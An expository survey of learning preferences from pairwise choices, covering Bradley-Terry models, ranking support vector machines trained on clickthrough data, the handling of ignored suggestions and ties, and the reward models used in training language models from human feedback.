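# Learning human preferences from pairwise choices: ranking support vector machines and the reward models that followed

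## Utility functions, comparisons and margins

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses records of people's choices to predict which options they would prefer in new cases. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) covers records of choices between two options, acceptances and refusals of a single option, and longer ranked lists. Many methods turn such records into a scoring function, which gives every option a number so that a computer can pick the highest. Around 2000, researchers began to learn scoring functions from clicks on search results, using the ranking support vector machine. Developers of language models now learn them from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and call the result a reward model. Both methods draw on older ideas from economics, psychology and statistics.

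### Order without distance

Economists call such a scoring function a utility function. The formal definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Utility theory* starts from a preference relation that is complete and transitive. The relation is complete if a person can rank any two options, and transitive if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A function u represents these preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B.

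Suppose someone prefers draft A of a letter to draft B, and draft B to draft C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, but so do 1000, 2 and −50. Any function that keeps the order predicts the same choices, so we can't infer from the choices how big the steps are or where zero lies. Scores are ordinal if only their order is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of their differences are meaningful too. Temperature is cardinal in this sense. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and makes each degree smaller, but if one rise is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

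Economists at first understood utility as an amount of pleasure that determined preference, but they gave up cardinal scores for a practical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure that amount, and he wanted social scientists to use only the order of preferences. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and argued for dropping cardinal utility altogether. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recovered a cardinal scale by using choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between draft B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. Hardly anyone collects such choices when training a search engine or a chatbot, so the distances between scores have to come from another source.

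### Comparing and rating

An obvious remedy is to ask people for numbers. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this against pairwise choices in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. In each experiment, some of the 100 participants gave a number for every item, and the others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the numbers into an order and counted the errors in both groups.

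People who compared items were more accurate and faster than people who gave numbers on all seven tasks. When judging distances between cities, those who compared were wrong 17% of the time, while the numbers from the other group implied the wrong order 46% of the time. The median times were 84 seconds for comparing and 305 seconds for giving numbers. The gap in accuracy was much smaller on the tasks closest to matters of taste. For advertising taglines, which have no right answer, "error" meant disagreement between participants, and the rates were 29% for comparing and 31% for giving numbers. The case for comparing therefore rests partly on the time it saves, and less on improved consistency where opinions differ.

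These results show that ratings can contain less information than comparisons, even though anyone can sort ratings into an order. Shah and colleagues argue that people do not compare items by first rating each one and then subtracting. Raters also differ in how generous they are, and the same rater may drift over time, which does less harm when both items are side by side.

A comparison does carry less information per judgment, since it provides one bit while a rating between 0 and 100 can take as many as a hundred values. The same researchers calculated how fast the best possible estimate improves as judgments accumulate. With both kinds of data, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of judgments, so comparisons give the better estimate only when the noise in each one is low enough. The researchers recommend collecting a few judgments of both kinds on items with known answers before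 choosing.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the same choice when they asked people to judge one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. They chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Comparisons also had an advantage unrelated to human psychology. On the robot tasks, they still worked much better than scores when a program that knew the true reward replaced the human, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

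The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an early language-model project that let people mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The developers reduced these marks to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

### Distances from inconsistent choices

People do not always choose the same way when given the same options. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting many times. The observer's impression of each specimen fluctuates, so the verdict sometimes changes. The closer the specimens are in quality, the more often it changes. The share of judgments that favour the first specimen therefore measures the difference in quality between the two.

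Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve, and took their spread as the unit. In the simplest version of the law, where every specimen fluctuates equally, a specimen that beats another 76% of the time lies one unit above it. The zero point is arbitrary and can be set at any specimen. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method's internal consistency can be checked. For example, the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to the distance from A to C.

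The version now standard in machine learning replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, devised it for chess in the 1920s, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. In practice the two curves usually give very similar results. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength of the two. With the logarithm of the strength as the score u, this becomes

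P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The formula depends only on the score gap, which is the preferred option's score minus the other's. For a gap of 1, it gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so people should prefer the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, with a gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 points.

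Adding 10 to every score changes none of these percentages, so the zero point is still arbitrary. Doubling every score does change them, from 73% to 88% in the example. The model therefore gives the scores a scale, but only by assuming something about how people err. Under that assumption, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so people should prefer A to C 90% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. Estimating the scores also requires some disagreement in the data, because if one option wins every comparison, no finite score is high enough for it.

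Even if the Bradley-Terry model fits, a large gap in utility between two answers may not mean that the difference is important. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two corrections to a chatbot's answers, one removing an obvious spelling error and the other removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers each corrected answer to the original, so the model assigns both improvements the same gap. The gap measures how reliably people agree on which answer is better, and they readily agree even when the difference is trivial.

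The size of a preference matters when a developer has to trade one improvement against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's main example, one language model fixes a medical error while its rival writes slightly better answers to two other questions. The rival wins two comparisons out of three, though almost anyone would rather have the first model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no procedure that uses only comparisons between answers to the same question can always find the best available model. They propose asking people how much they would pay for each improvement, and they collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This made labelling take roughly 6 to 10% longer. Training on the amounts cut the error in predicting them for new pairs by 56%, compared with training on plain choices. This is good evidence that the amounts contain more than noise, but weaker evidence that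 they measure importance correctly, since nobody actually paid and the test used the same kind of label as the training.

### Linear classifiers and their margins

Giving each option its own strength, as chess ratings do for players, is of little use for a web page or an answer that nobody has compared before. To score new options, a method needs features, which are numbers that describe each option, such as the length of a page or how often a search term occurs in it. The simplest scoring function, written w·x, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

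A linear classifier adds a constant b to such a sum and assigns an example to one class if w·x + b is positive and to the other if it is negative. The points where w·x + b is zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more.

If one straight boundary can separate the two classes, usually many can. The textbook chapter *Support vector machines* gives the intuition that a boundary through the middle of the empty space between the classes seems better than one that almost touches some of the examples. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, and a support vector machine picks the boundary with the largest margin. The nearest examples are called support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

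The margin is a distance, which is easy to confuse with a score. Weights of 3 and 4 form a vector of length 5, so an example with a score of 10 lies 10 / 5 = 2 units from the boundary. Doubling the weights and the constant raises the score to 20, but the boundary stays in place and the example is still 2 units away. Sojka concludes in the lecture slides *Support Vector Machines* that the size of the weights must be constrained, because otherwise the scores can grow without any improvement in the classifier. The usual solution is to require a score of at least 1 on the correct side for every example and find the shortest weight vector that meets this requirement. The nearest examples then lie at a distance of 1 divided by the vector's length, so the shortest vector gives the largest margin. A ranking support vector machine applies the same method to preference pairs, which are records that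 someone preferred one option to another, and requires a score gap of at least 1 for each pair.

### Two ways to penalise a wrong order

In real data, one set of weights can rarely reproduce every choice. People contradict themselves and each other, and a weighted sum of a few features may be too simple to reproduce even consistent choices. Training therefore uses a loss function, which gives each preference pair a penalty based on how well the scores fit the choice, and searches for the weights with the lowest total penalty.

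The hinge loss, which comes from support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − score gap). It is zero once the gap reaches the target of 1, and grows linearly as the gap falls below that. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−score gap)), with the natural logarithm. Lambert derives it from the Bradley-Terry model as the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the choice the person made. For a score gap of 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Minimising the total logistic loss therefore means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

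| Score gap | Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 27% | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 0.13 |

A negative gap means the scores put the pair in the wrong order. Both losses penalise this most heavily, and both still penalise a tie. From a gap of 1 onwards, the hinge loss is zero, while the logistic loss keeps falling but never reaches zero.

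### Reward models

A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In a game, the rules determine the reward, but nobody can write down a rule for a goal such as "write a helpful answer", and a person could not grade all the attempts that training requires. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore uses a reward model's scores instead. Lambert divides the method into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal description of an answer into a single number. Comparisons don't determine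 where zero lies on the scale, so developers have to set it themselves; Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero.

That extra layer computes a weighted sum of features, like the score w·x of a linear classifier, except that the network also learns the features. The standard training loss is logistic and depends only on the score gap. The formulas for a reward model and a ranking support vector machine differ mainly in the loss and the source of the features. The two methods also learn from different records of human choice, and ranking search results puts far less pressure on a score than a training process that keeps looking for outputs that raise it.

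## Ranking support vector machines, 1999 to 2002

In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999) trained a support vector machine on pairs of documents to learn which of two documents was more relevant to a question. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) applied nearly the same method to clicks on search results. Both use algebra to turn ranking into classification.

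### From preferences to difference vectors

Suppose two features describe a web page: how many words of the search query appear in its title, and how many other search engines list it in their top ten. Page a has the features (3, 1) and page b has (1, 2). If a user prefers a to b, the scoring function should satisfy w·a > w·b. Moving both terms to one side gives

w·(a − b) > 0.

The vector a − b, here (2, −1), is the difference vector of the pair. A linear classifier has to meet the same condition for every positive example, so each preference pair gives one positive training example, a − b, and one negative example, b − a. Weights that classify all the difference vectors correctly also order all the pairs correctly, so any program that trains linear classifiers can learn to rank.

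This classifier doesn't need the usual constant b, because b would cancel out of every difference between two scores. Joachims (2006) points out in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time* that such a constant is equivalent to an extra feature with the same value for every example, and that subtraction turns this feature into zero. The boundary between the two classes of difference vectors therefore passes through the origin, which is halfway between each vector and its negative.

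### The optimisation problem

A ranking support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a score gap of at least 1. When preferences conflict, no weights can do this, so each pair also gets a slack ξ, the amount by which its gap may fall short. Training solves the following problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair i.

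Here aᵢ is the preferred option of pair i, bᵢ is the other option, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The number C sets how heavily slack is penalized. A large C makes the weights fit nearly every pair, even if the vector has to be long, and lowering C allows more violations in exchange for a shorter vector. At the solution, each slack equals the pair's hinge loss.

Suppose the user also prefers page c, with features (1, 3), to page d, with features (2, 2). The difference vector is (−1, 1). If C is large enough, the solution is w = (2, 3), which gives both pairs a gap of exactly 1. Pages a, b, c and d then score 9, 8, 11 and 10. The function ranks c above a, although the user never compared them.

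Joachims notes that finding the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in practical time. Minimising the total slack is much easier, because the problem is convex and has no local optima in which an algorithm could get stuck. The total slack is also never smaller than the number of wrongly ordered pairs, since each of them needs a slack of at least 1. However, one pair with a gap of −9 adds as much slack as ten ties, so a few badly misplaced pairs can have a large influence on the weights.

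### Kernels and curved utility functions

The same solution comes out of a second problem, called the dual, which has one unknown multiplier αᵢ for each preference pair:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ (aᵢ − bᵢ)·(aⱼ − bⱼ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

The multipliers determine the weights, since w = Σᵢ αᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ). In the example they are 5 and 8, and 5 × (2, −1) + 8 × (−1, 1) = (2, 3), so any C of at least 8 is large enough. A pair whose gap exceeds 1 has a multiplier of zero and does not affect the weights. The dual that Herbrich and colleagues printed also requires the multipliers of the two classes to have equal sums, as in classifiers with a constant. Ranking does not need this condition, which would force all the multipliers to zero if every pair listed the preferred option first.

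The dual uses the features only in products of difference vectors, and each of these expands into four products of single options:

(a − b)·(c − d) = a·c − a·d − b·c + b·d.

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that replaces each of these products with the product of two richer descriptions, without the need to write those descriptions out. The utility function then becomes

U(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ [K(aᵢ, x) − K(bᵢ, x)].

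The kernel (x·x′ + 1)² has the same effect as adding the squares and pairwise products of the features as new features. Herbrich and colleagues used it to learn the utility function 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), which is high in two opposite corners of a square and low in the other two. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ has that shape, but a sum that also includes x₁x₂ does. Scoring a new option with a kernel is slower because it requires comparing the option with stored training options, while a linear function needs only one weighted sum.

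### Ranks as intervals

Herbrich and colleagues started with labelled documents rather than pairs. The labels were categories such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant", and the task was to predict the label of a new document. Statisticians call this ordinal regression. It differs from ordinary classification, which ignores the order of the labels, and from ordinary regression, which needs numbers for the distances between them.

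"Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression" assumes that each document has a hidden utility and that each label covers an interval on the utility line. In one of its simulations, thresholds at −1, −0.1, 0.25 and 1 divide the line into five ranks of unequal width. The loss function works on pairs of documents with different labels and counts an error whenever the predicted ranks fail to reproduce the order of the labels. The paper proves that the average of this loss equals, up to a constant factor, the error of a classifier on pairs, which justifies training on difference vectors. After learning the weights, the method sets each threshold halfway between the utilities of the two closest documents from neighbouring ranks.

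In the simulation, Herbrich and colleagues drew training sets of 5 to 45 points and averaged the results over 100 draws. Their method ordered new points better than a support vector machine that treated the five ranks as unrelated classes. A support vector machine for regression did almost as well, which they attributed to its settings happening to suit the thresholds. They also tried their method on OHSUMED, a collection of medical documents, using a question about hormone treatment and blood lipids with 107 labelled documents. Trained on 6 to 24 of these, it again beat the classifier. This is evidence that using the order of the labels helps, but it covers only one real question, for which they did not report a comparison with regression.

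### Why pairs that share an option count for less

Herbrich and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for preferring large score gaps. If a scoring function orders all t training pairs correctly, then with probability 1 − δ its chance of misordering a new pair is at most

(2/t) × [k log₂(8et/k) log₂(32t) + log₂(8t/δ)].

The number k measures how flexible the class of scoring functions is by counting how many options its members can arrange in any order while keeping a certain gap between them. Requiring a wider gap lowers k, which tightens the bound. The theorem assumes that the options are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the function makes no errors on the training pairs. Real preferences rarely allow an error-free fit, and the theorem does not cover the version of the method with slack, which permits errors.

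Another difficulty with t is that pairs sharing an option are not separate pieces of evidence. If an expert wrongly labels one document as relevant, every pair that contains it may be wrong in the same way. A thousand options with different ranks form 499,500 pairs, but these contain far less information than the same number of pairs of fresh options. With k = 10 and δ = 5%, entering all the pairs gives a low bound of 1.9%. The thousand options can form only 500 pairs with no option in common, and entering t = 500 gives a bound of 5.7, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

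Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis worked out how to handle this dependence in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. A U-statistic is an average over all the pairs, or larger groups, in a sample. They showed that the gap between the learned rule and the best rule of its class shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options. This guarantee is no better than the one for n/2 pairs that don't overlap. But using all the pairs reduces the variance of the error estimate, and under certain assumptions about the noise, they used this to prove a faster rate.

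If the number of options limits what a method can learn, the method can save work by leaving out many of the pairs without losing much. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) develops this idea with incomplete U-statistics, which average over a sample of the pairs.

### The cost of many pairs

If n options all have different ranks, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of pairs to train on. SVM-Light, the program Joachims used in 2002, could not handle more than about 4,000 labelled examples when it had to form all their pairs.

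Joachims eliminated most of this computation in 2006 without dropping any pairs. Each training step needs a sum of difference vectors, and the same document appears in many of them. If a document is preferred in 40 of the pairs in the sum and rejected in 15, it contributes 25 times its feature vector. The program needs only these counts, which it can find by sorting the documents by their current scores. For sparse features, training time then grows as n log n, where n is the number of documents, instead of with the number of pairs. Joachims trained a ranking function on 804,414 Reuters documents in about five minutes.

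That algorithm is fast only if there are few different ranks, because it goes through the data once per rank. Airola, Pahikkala and Salakoski (2010), in *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees*, stored the labels in a search tree, which made the speed independent of the number of ranks. On 512,000 documents whose labels were arbitrary real numbers, their program took 18 minutes, while a later program by Joachims took 83 hours.

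Slow training also made ranking support vector machines look less accurate than they were. *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs* (Chapelle and Keerthi, 2009) found that published benchmark results for the method came from runs of SVM-Light that stopped after 5,000 iterations, before training was complete, which made it appear to be one of the worst in the comparison. When Chapelle and Keerthi trained it fully, on about 350,000 pairs per training set, it had the best published result on OHSUMED.

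*Ranking with Large Margin Principle* describes two methods that change the problem by separating neighbouring ranks directly, so its size is twice the number of options. Both methods need a rank label for each option and can't use a bare statement that someone preferred one option to another. *Active Sampling of Pairs and Points for Large-scale Linear Bipartite Ranking* (2017) describes a method that still uses pairs but selects only some of them for training.

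### Clicks as preferences

Joachims wanted training data that cost nothing to collect. People seldom grade search results when asked, but every search engine can record which results they click. Joachims had evidence that a click does not necessarily mean the page is relevant. An earlier experiment with a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University had compared three ranking methods of clearly different quality, with about 1,400 queries for each. The average position of the clicked results was practically the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. Users apparently clicked whatever looked most promising among the results they saw, however good or bad those were overall.

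A click does say something about the results that the user passed over. Joachims's example is a user who searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. Assuming that people read from top to bottom, this user saw result 2 before clicking on 3, and saw 2, 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on 7. This gives five preferences:

- result 3 over result 2
- result 7 over results 2, 4, 5 and 6.

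The click on result 1 gives no preference, because no result is ranked above it. The rule also does not rank the three clicked results against each other, and it gives no preferences involving results 8 to 10, which the user may not have read.

All five preferences contradict the order on the screen, as does every preference the rule produces, so a program trained only on such preferences could fit the data by reversing each list. For each clicked page, Joachims added 50 artificial preferences that ranked it above other pages drawn at random from the candidates. These helped keep the learned ranking close to those of the original search engines.

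Joachims also differed from Herbrich and colleagues in comparing pages only if they had appeared in response to the same query. In ordinal regression all documents lie on the same scale, but in his method scores for different queries need not be comparable. He measured ranking quality with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of five pages disagree on three of the ten pairs, τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

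### The comparison with Google

Joachims built a search engine called Striver, which sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, then ranked the combined results itself. Its ranking features included a page's position in each of the five engines, the similarity between the query and the page's title, and about 20,000 more for attributes such as the page's domain.

Joachims first tested the ranking support vector machine on his own 112 queries from October 2001. After training on up to 80 of them, it violated about 10% of the preferences from the remaining queries. Google and MSNSearch violated considerably more. The comparison put them at a disadvantage because the lists shown on the screen had combined their two rankings, and clicks produced preferences only where the combined ranking was wrong.

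In the second, fairer test, about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver as their ordinary search engine. Joachims trained the ranking function on 260 of their queries and then compared it with three alternatives until early December. One of these, Toprank, merged the results of the five engines without any learning. It listed every page that any engine had ranked first, then every page that any had ranked second, and so on.

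For each query, Striver merged the learned ranking with one of the alternatives into a single list. Down to any position, the list contained almost the same number of top results from each ranking, and users could not tell which ranking a result came from. Users with no preference between the rankings should therefore click equally often on results from both.

| Learned ranking against | More clicks on learned | More clicks on the alternative | Tie | No clicks | Queries |
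|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95% level. The result against Google doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because Striver could draw on Google's ranking and four others. Toprank had access to the same five engines, so the score of 21 to 9 against it is the best evidence that the training itself helped, though only 30 queries in that comparison had a winner.

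Because the function is linear, Joachims could read its weights. Similarity between the query and a page's title had the largest weight, at 0.60, followed by a place in Google's top ten, at 0.48. Pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, got a bonus of 0.22, and long addresses counted against a page. These weights are plausible for a group of computer scientists, but they also point to a limit of the test. Striver showed users only the title and address of each page, so a click meant that a page looked relevant before anyone had read it. Joachims reports that evaluations by this kind of merged list agreed with manual judgments of relevance in earlier work. He left open how easily one user could manipulate the ranking by repeatedly clicking the same links.

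### Learning comparisons first and an order second

A scoring function cannot represent a cycle of preferences, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If w·(a − b) and w·(b − c) are both positive, their sum w·(a − c) is positive too, so c cannot beat a. In training, a ranking support vector machine handles such a conflict by allowing slack on at least one of the pairs. Herbrich and colleagues knew that ruling out cycles could be a restriction, since the best possible predictions for separate pairs sometimes form one. Clémençon and colleagues describe cases in which a scoring function can match those predictions, such as when each label equals a true value plus symmetric noise independent of the option.

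In *Learning to Order Things* (1999), Cohen, Schapire and Singer first learn a function PREF(u, v), whose value, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly u should come before v. These preferences can be circular, with u preferred to v, v to w, and w to u. The method then looks for the order that agrees best with all of them.

PREF is a weighted vote among "ranking experts", such as different search engines. They all start with equal weights. After each query, the algorithm calculates each expert's loss, the share of the user's preferences that the expert got wrong, and multiplies the expert's weight by β raised to that loss. With β = 0.5, an expert that was wrong about every pair loses half its weight relative to one that was right about all of them. For this value of β, Cohen and colleagues prove that the total loss of the vote is at most about 1.39 times that of the best single expert, plus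 2 ln N for N experts. This guarantee holds for any sequence of feedback, whereas the bound for ordinal regression depends on random sampling.

In the second stage, finding the best order for a given PREF is harder than sorting options by the scores from a scoring function. The problem is NP-complete, even when PREF is a vote among simple experts, so Cohen and colleagues used a greedy algorithm. For each option, it adds up the preferences in its favour and subtracts those against it. It puts the option with the highest total first, then repeats the calculation for the rest.

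Suppose PREF gives 0.9 for a over b, 0.8 for b over c, and 0.6 for c over a, with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the reverse directions. Subtracting the preferences against each item from those for it gives totals of 0.6 for a, −0.2 for b and −0.4 for c. The algorithm puts a first and then b before c, overriding only the weakest of the three preferences. Its order always achieves at least half the agreement of the best order. This guarantee is modest, because taking the better of any order and its reverse achieves the same. In tests on small problems, an improved version came within about 5% of the optimum.

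Cohen and colleagues tested the whole method on searches for the home pages of 210 machine learning researchers and 290 universities. The experts were different ways of phrasing the Altavista query, 16 for the researchers and 22 for the universities. One version of the training feedback ranked the correct page above all others. Another simulated a click and ranked the correct page above only those listed before it, the rule that Joachims later applied to real users.

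For the researchers' pages, the average position of the correct page was 4.9 with either kind of feedback, compared with 5.3 for the best single expert and 7.7 when the query was just the person's name. Full feedback put the correct page first more often, for 114 researchers compared with 93 after training on simulated clicks. The best single expert did so for 119. Every query had exactly one correct page and the simulated user always clicked on it, so the training data contained none of the mistaken or missing clicks that Cohen and colleagues expected from real people.

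## Learning from accepted, declined and ignored suggestions, 2000 to 2011

A search engine shows ten results at once, so a click provides a comparison between one page and others on the same screen. Other programs make one suggestion at a time, such as a meeting or a new setting, and the user accepts, declines or ignores it. These responses are implicit feedback, or evidence of preference from ordinary use of a program. They take no extra work to collect, but none of them includes a second option for comparison. A developer has to decide which preference pairs they imply before training a ranking support vector machine on them.

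### What an ignored suggestion means

The obvious rule is to rank every accepted suggestion above every declined one. This assumes that all options lie on one scale, even when the responses are weeks apart. But someone may decline a useful meeting in a full week and accept a dull one in an empty week. Joachims avoided this problem by comparing pages only within the same query. The assumption is safer if the features also describe the circumstances, such as how many free hours were left in the week.

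Ignored suggestions are harder to interpret. A developer could treat one as:

- a middle grade, better than a declined suggestion and worse than an accepted one, which assumes that people take the trouble to decline what they dislike
- a weak refusal, worse than an accepted suggestion, though the evidence is less reliable than an explicit "no"
- a tie with some other suggestion, which assumes that the user saw both and did not care which was better
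- missing data, since the user may have been busy or may never have seen it
- worse than a declined suggestion, which assumes that people answer only what deserves some thought.

A small example shows how much depends on this decision. Suppose a calendar program describes each meeting request by its relevance to the user's work, from 0 to 5, and its length in hours. The user accepts request (3, 1), ignores (2, 2) and declines (2, 4).

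With "ignore" as the middle grade, the three difference vectors are (1, −1) for accepted over ignored, (0, −2) for ignored over declined and (1, −3) for accepted over declined. The ranking support vector machine's solution is w = (0.5, −0.5). If the developer drops the ignored request, only (1, −3) remains, and the solution is w = (0.1, −0.3).

Suppose a new request has relevance 5 and takes four hours. It is three points more relevant than the ignored request and takes two hours longer. If the ignored request is treated as a middle grade, each extra hour offsets one point of relevance, so the new request ranks higher than the ignored one. If the ignored request is dropped, each extra hour offsets three points, so the new request ranks lower.

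Treating "ignore" as a weak refusal gives results between these two. The pair (1, −1) stays in the data, but its slack gets a smaller penalty than the slack of the declined request. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of slack, the new request ranks just above the ignored one, and with a penalty of 0.1 it ranks just below. The order therefore depends on the penalty the developer chooses.

If "ignore" ranks below "decline", the solution is w = (2.5, 0.5), which scores longer meetings higher. The declined request differs from the ignored one only in being two hours longer, so the function can rank it higher only by giving length a positive weight.

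| Reading of "ignore" | Weights | Accepted (3, 1) | Ignored (2, 2) | Declined (2, 4) | New (5, 4) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle grade | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Weak refusal, penalty 0.2 | (0.22, −0.26) | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.60 | 0.06 |
| Weak refusal, penalty 0.1 | (0.16, −0.28) | 0.20 | −0.24 | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Missing data | (0.1, −0.3) | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Worse than declined | (2.5, 0.5) | 8 | 6 | 7 | 14.5 |

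Each set of weights orders the three known requests as its reading requires, so a good fit to the training data can't show which reading is right. More data of the same kind would not settle the question. If a user accepts 10 suggestions, declines 10 and ignores 80, the middle-grade reading produces 1,700 pairs, and 1,600 of them include an ignored suggestion. The developer's assumption about ignoring then influences the weights far more than the explicit answers do. Records of what was on the screen help limit this influence, because an assistant can use them to leave out suggestions that the user probably never saw, much as Joachims's rule does for clicks.

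A model can also learn from acceptances and refusals without pairing them with each other. Accepting a meeting shows that the person prefers it to no meeting, and declining shows the reverse. If "no meeting" has an unknown utility θ, accepted requests should score at least θ + 1 and declined ones at most θ − 1. These are the conditions for an ordinary support vector classifier with −θ as its constant. For the accepted and declined requests above, the solution is w = (0.2, −0.6) and θ = −1, which has the same exchange rate between hours and relevance as the weights for missing data. The classifier also learns the threshold θ, which a ranking support vector machine can't learn because constants cancel out of the differences between scores. The ranking machine can therefore find the best of several meetings but can't tell whether that meeting is worth suggesting.

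### Ties

A recorded tie is a judgement that two options are about equally good. An ordinary ranking support vector machine cannot learn from it, because each training pair needs a preferred option. *Support vector comparison machines* (Venuto, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) describes a method, SVMcompare, that learns from ties and can also predict them.

SVMcompare predicts a tie if the score gap between two options lies between −1 and 1, and a preference otherwise. It is trained to keep the gaps of tied pairs well inside this range and those of preference pairs well outside it. An ordinary support vector machine can do this by separating the difference vectors of preference pairs from those of tied pairs. Each tie enters the data twice, once in each direction, because neither option is preferred. Unlike a ranking support vector machine, SVMcompare needs the constant b, which determines how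 large a gap must be to count as a preference.

In the meeting example, suppose the ignored and declined requests are tied and both are worse than the accepted one. The solution is then w = (2, 0), which gives the accepted request a utility of 6 and the other two a utility of 4. Because the tied requests differ only in length, length gets a weight of zero, and the new four-hour request gets the highest score, 10.

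Developers can also enter a tie into a ranking support vector machine as two opposite preferences. For a score gap g, the two hinge losses add up to max(0, 1 − g) + max(0, 1 + g), which is 2 for every gap between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range. The combined loss therefore penalises gaps larger than 1 in either direction, but it is the same for a gap of 0.9 as for a gap of zero.

Venuto and colleagues compared SVMcompare with this workaround and with a ranking support vector machine that ignores ties during training and sets a threshold for them afterwards. One test used 5,000 people's ratings of different kinds of sushi on a five-point scale. Turning these ratings into pairs produced 17,832 ties and 7,168 preferences. In samples with equal numbers of both, SVMcompare made the fewest errors, followed by the workaround and then the method that ignored ties. However, the three did about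 equally well when scored across all possible thresholds, so on this data the advantage came mainly from placing the threshold better. In simulations where 90% of pairs were ties, SVMcompare and the workaround also learned a better scoring function than the method that ignored ties in two of the three cases.

SVMcompare also predicted chess results, where draws are common, more accurately than the Elo ratings used by the world chess federation. This is weaker evidence that learning from ties helps, because SVMcompare used statistics about the players in addition to their ratings, and the chess test did not include a ranking support vector machine.

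The ties in the sushi data came from people who gave two items the same rating. A person who ignores two meeting requests may not have compared them, or even read them, so treating the requests as tied assumes a judgement the person may not have made.

### Agents that recorded acceptances and refusals

An early meeting agent already put its user's responses in order. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, graded them from very positive to very negative:

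- cancelling or moving another meeting in order to attend
- accepting the invitation
- asking for a different time
- declining.

The agent stored each invitation with 32 details about the meeting and the user's calendar, together with the user's response. It predicted the response to a new invitation from the five most similar cases, not from a learned scoring function with margins. When a prediction was wrong, the user could tell the agent that it had misjudged the importance of, say, the person who sent the invitation. The agent then used the grades to adjust that person's importance by an amount that depended on how much more positive or negative the real response was than the predicted one.

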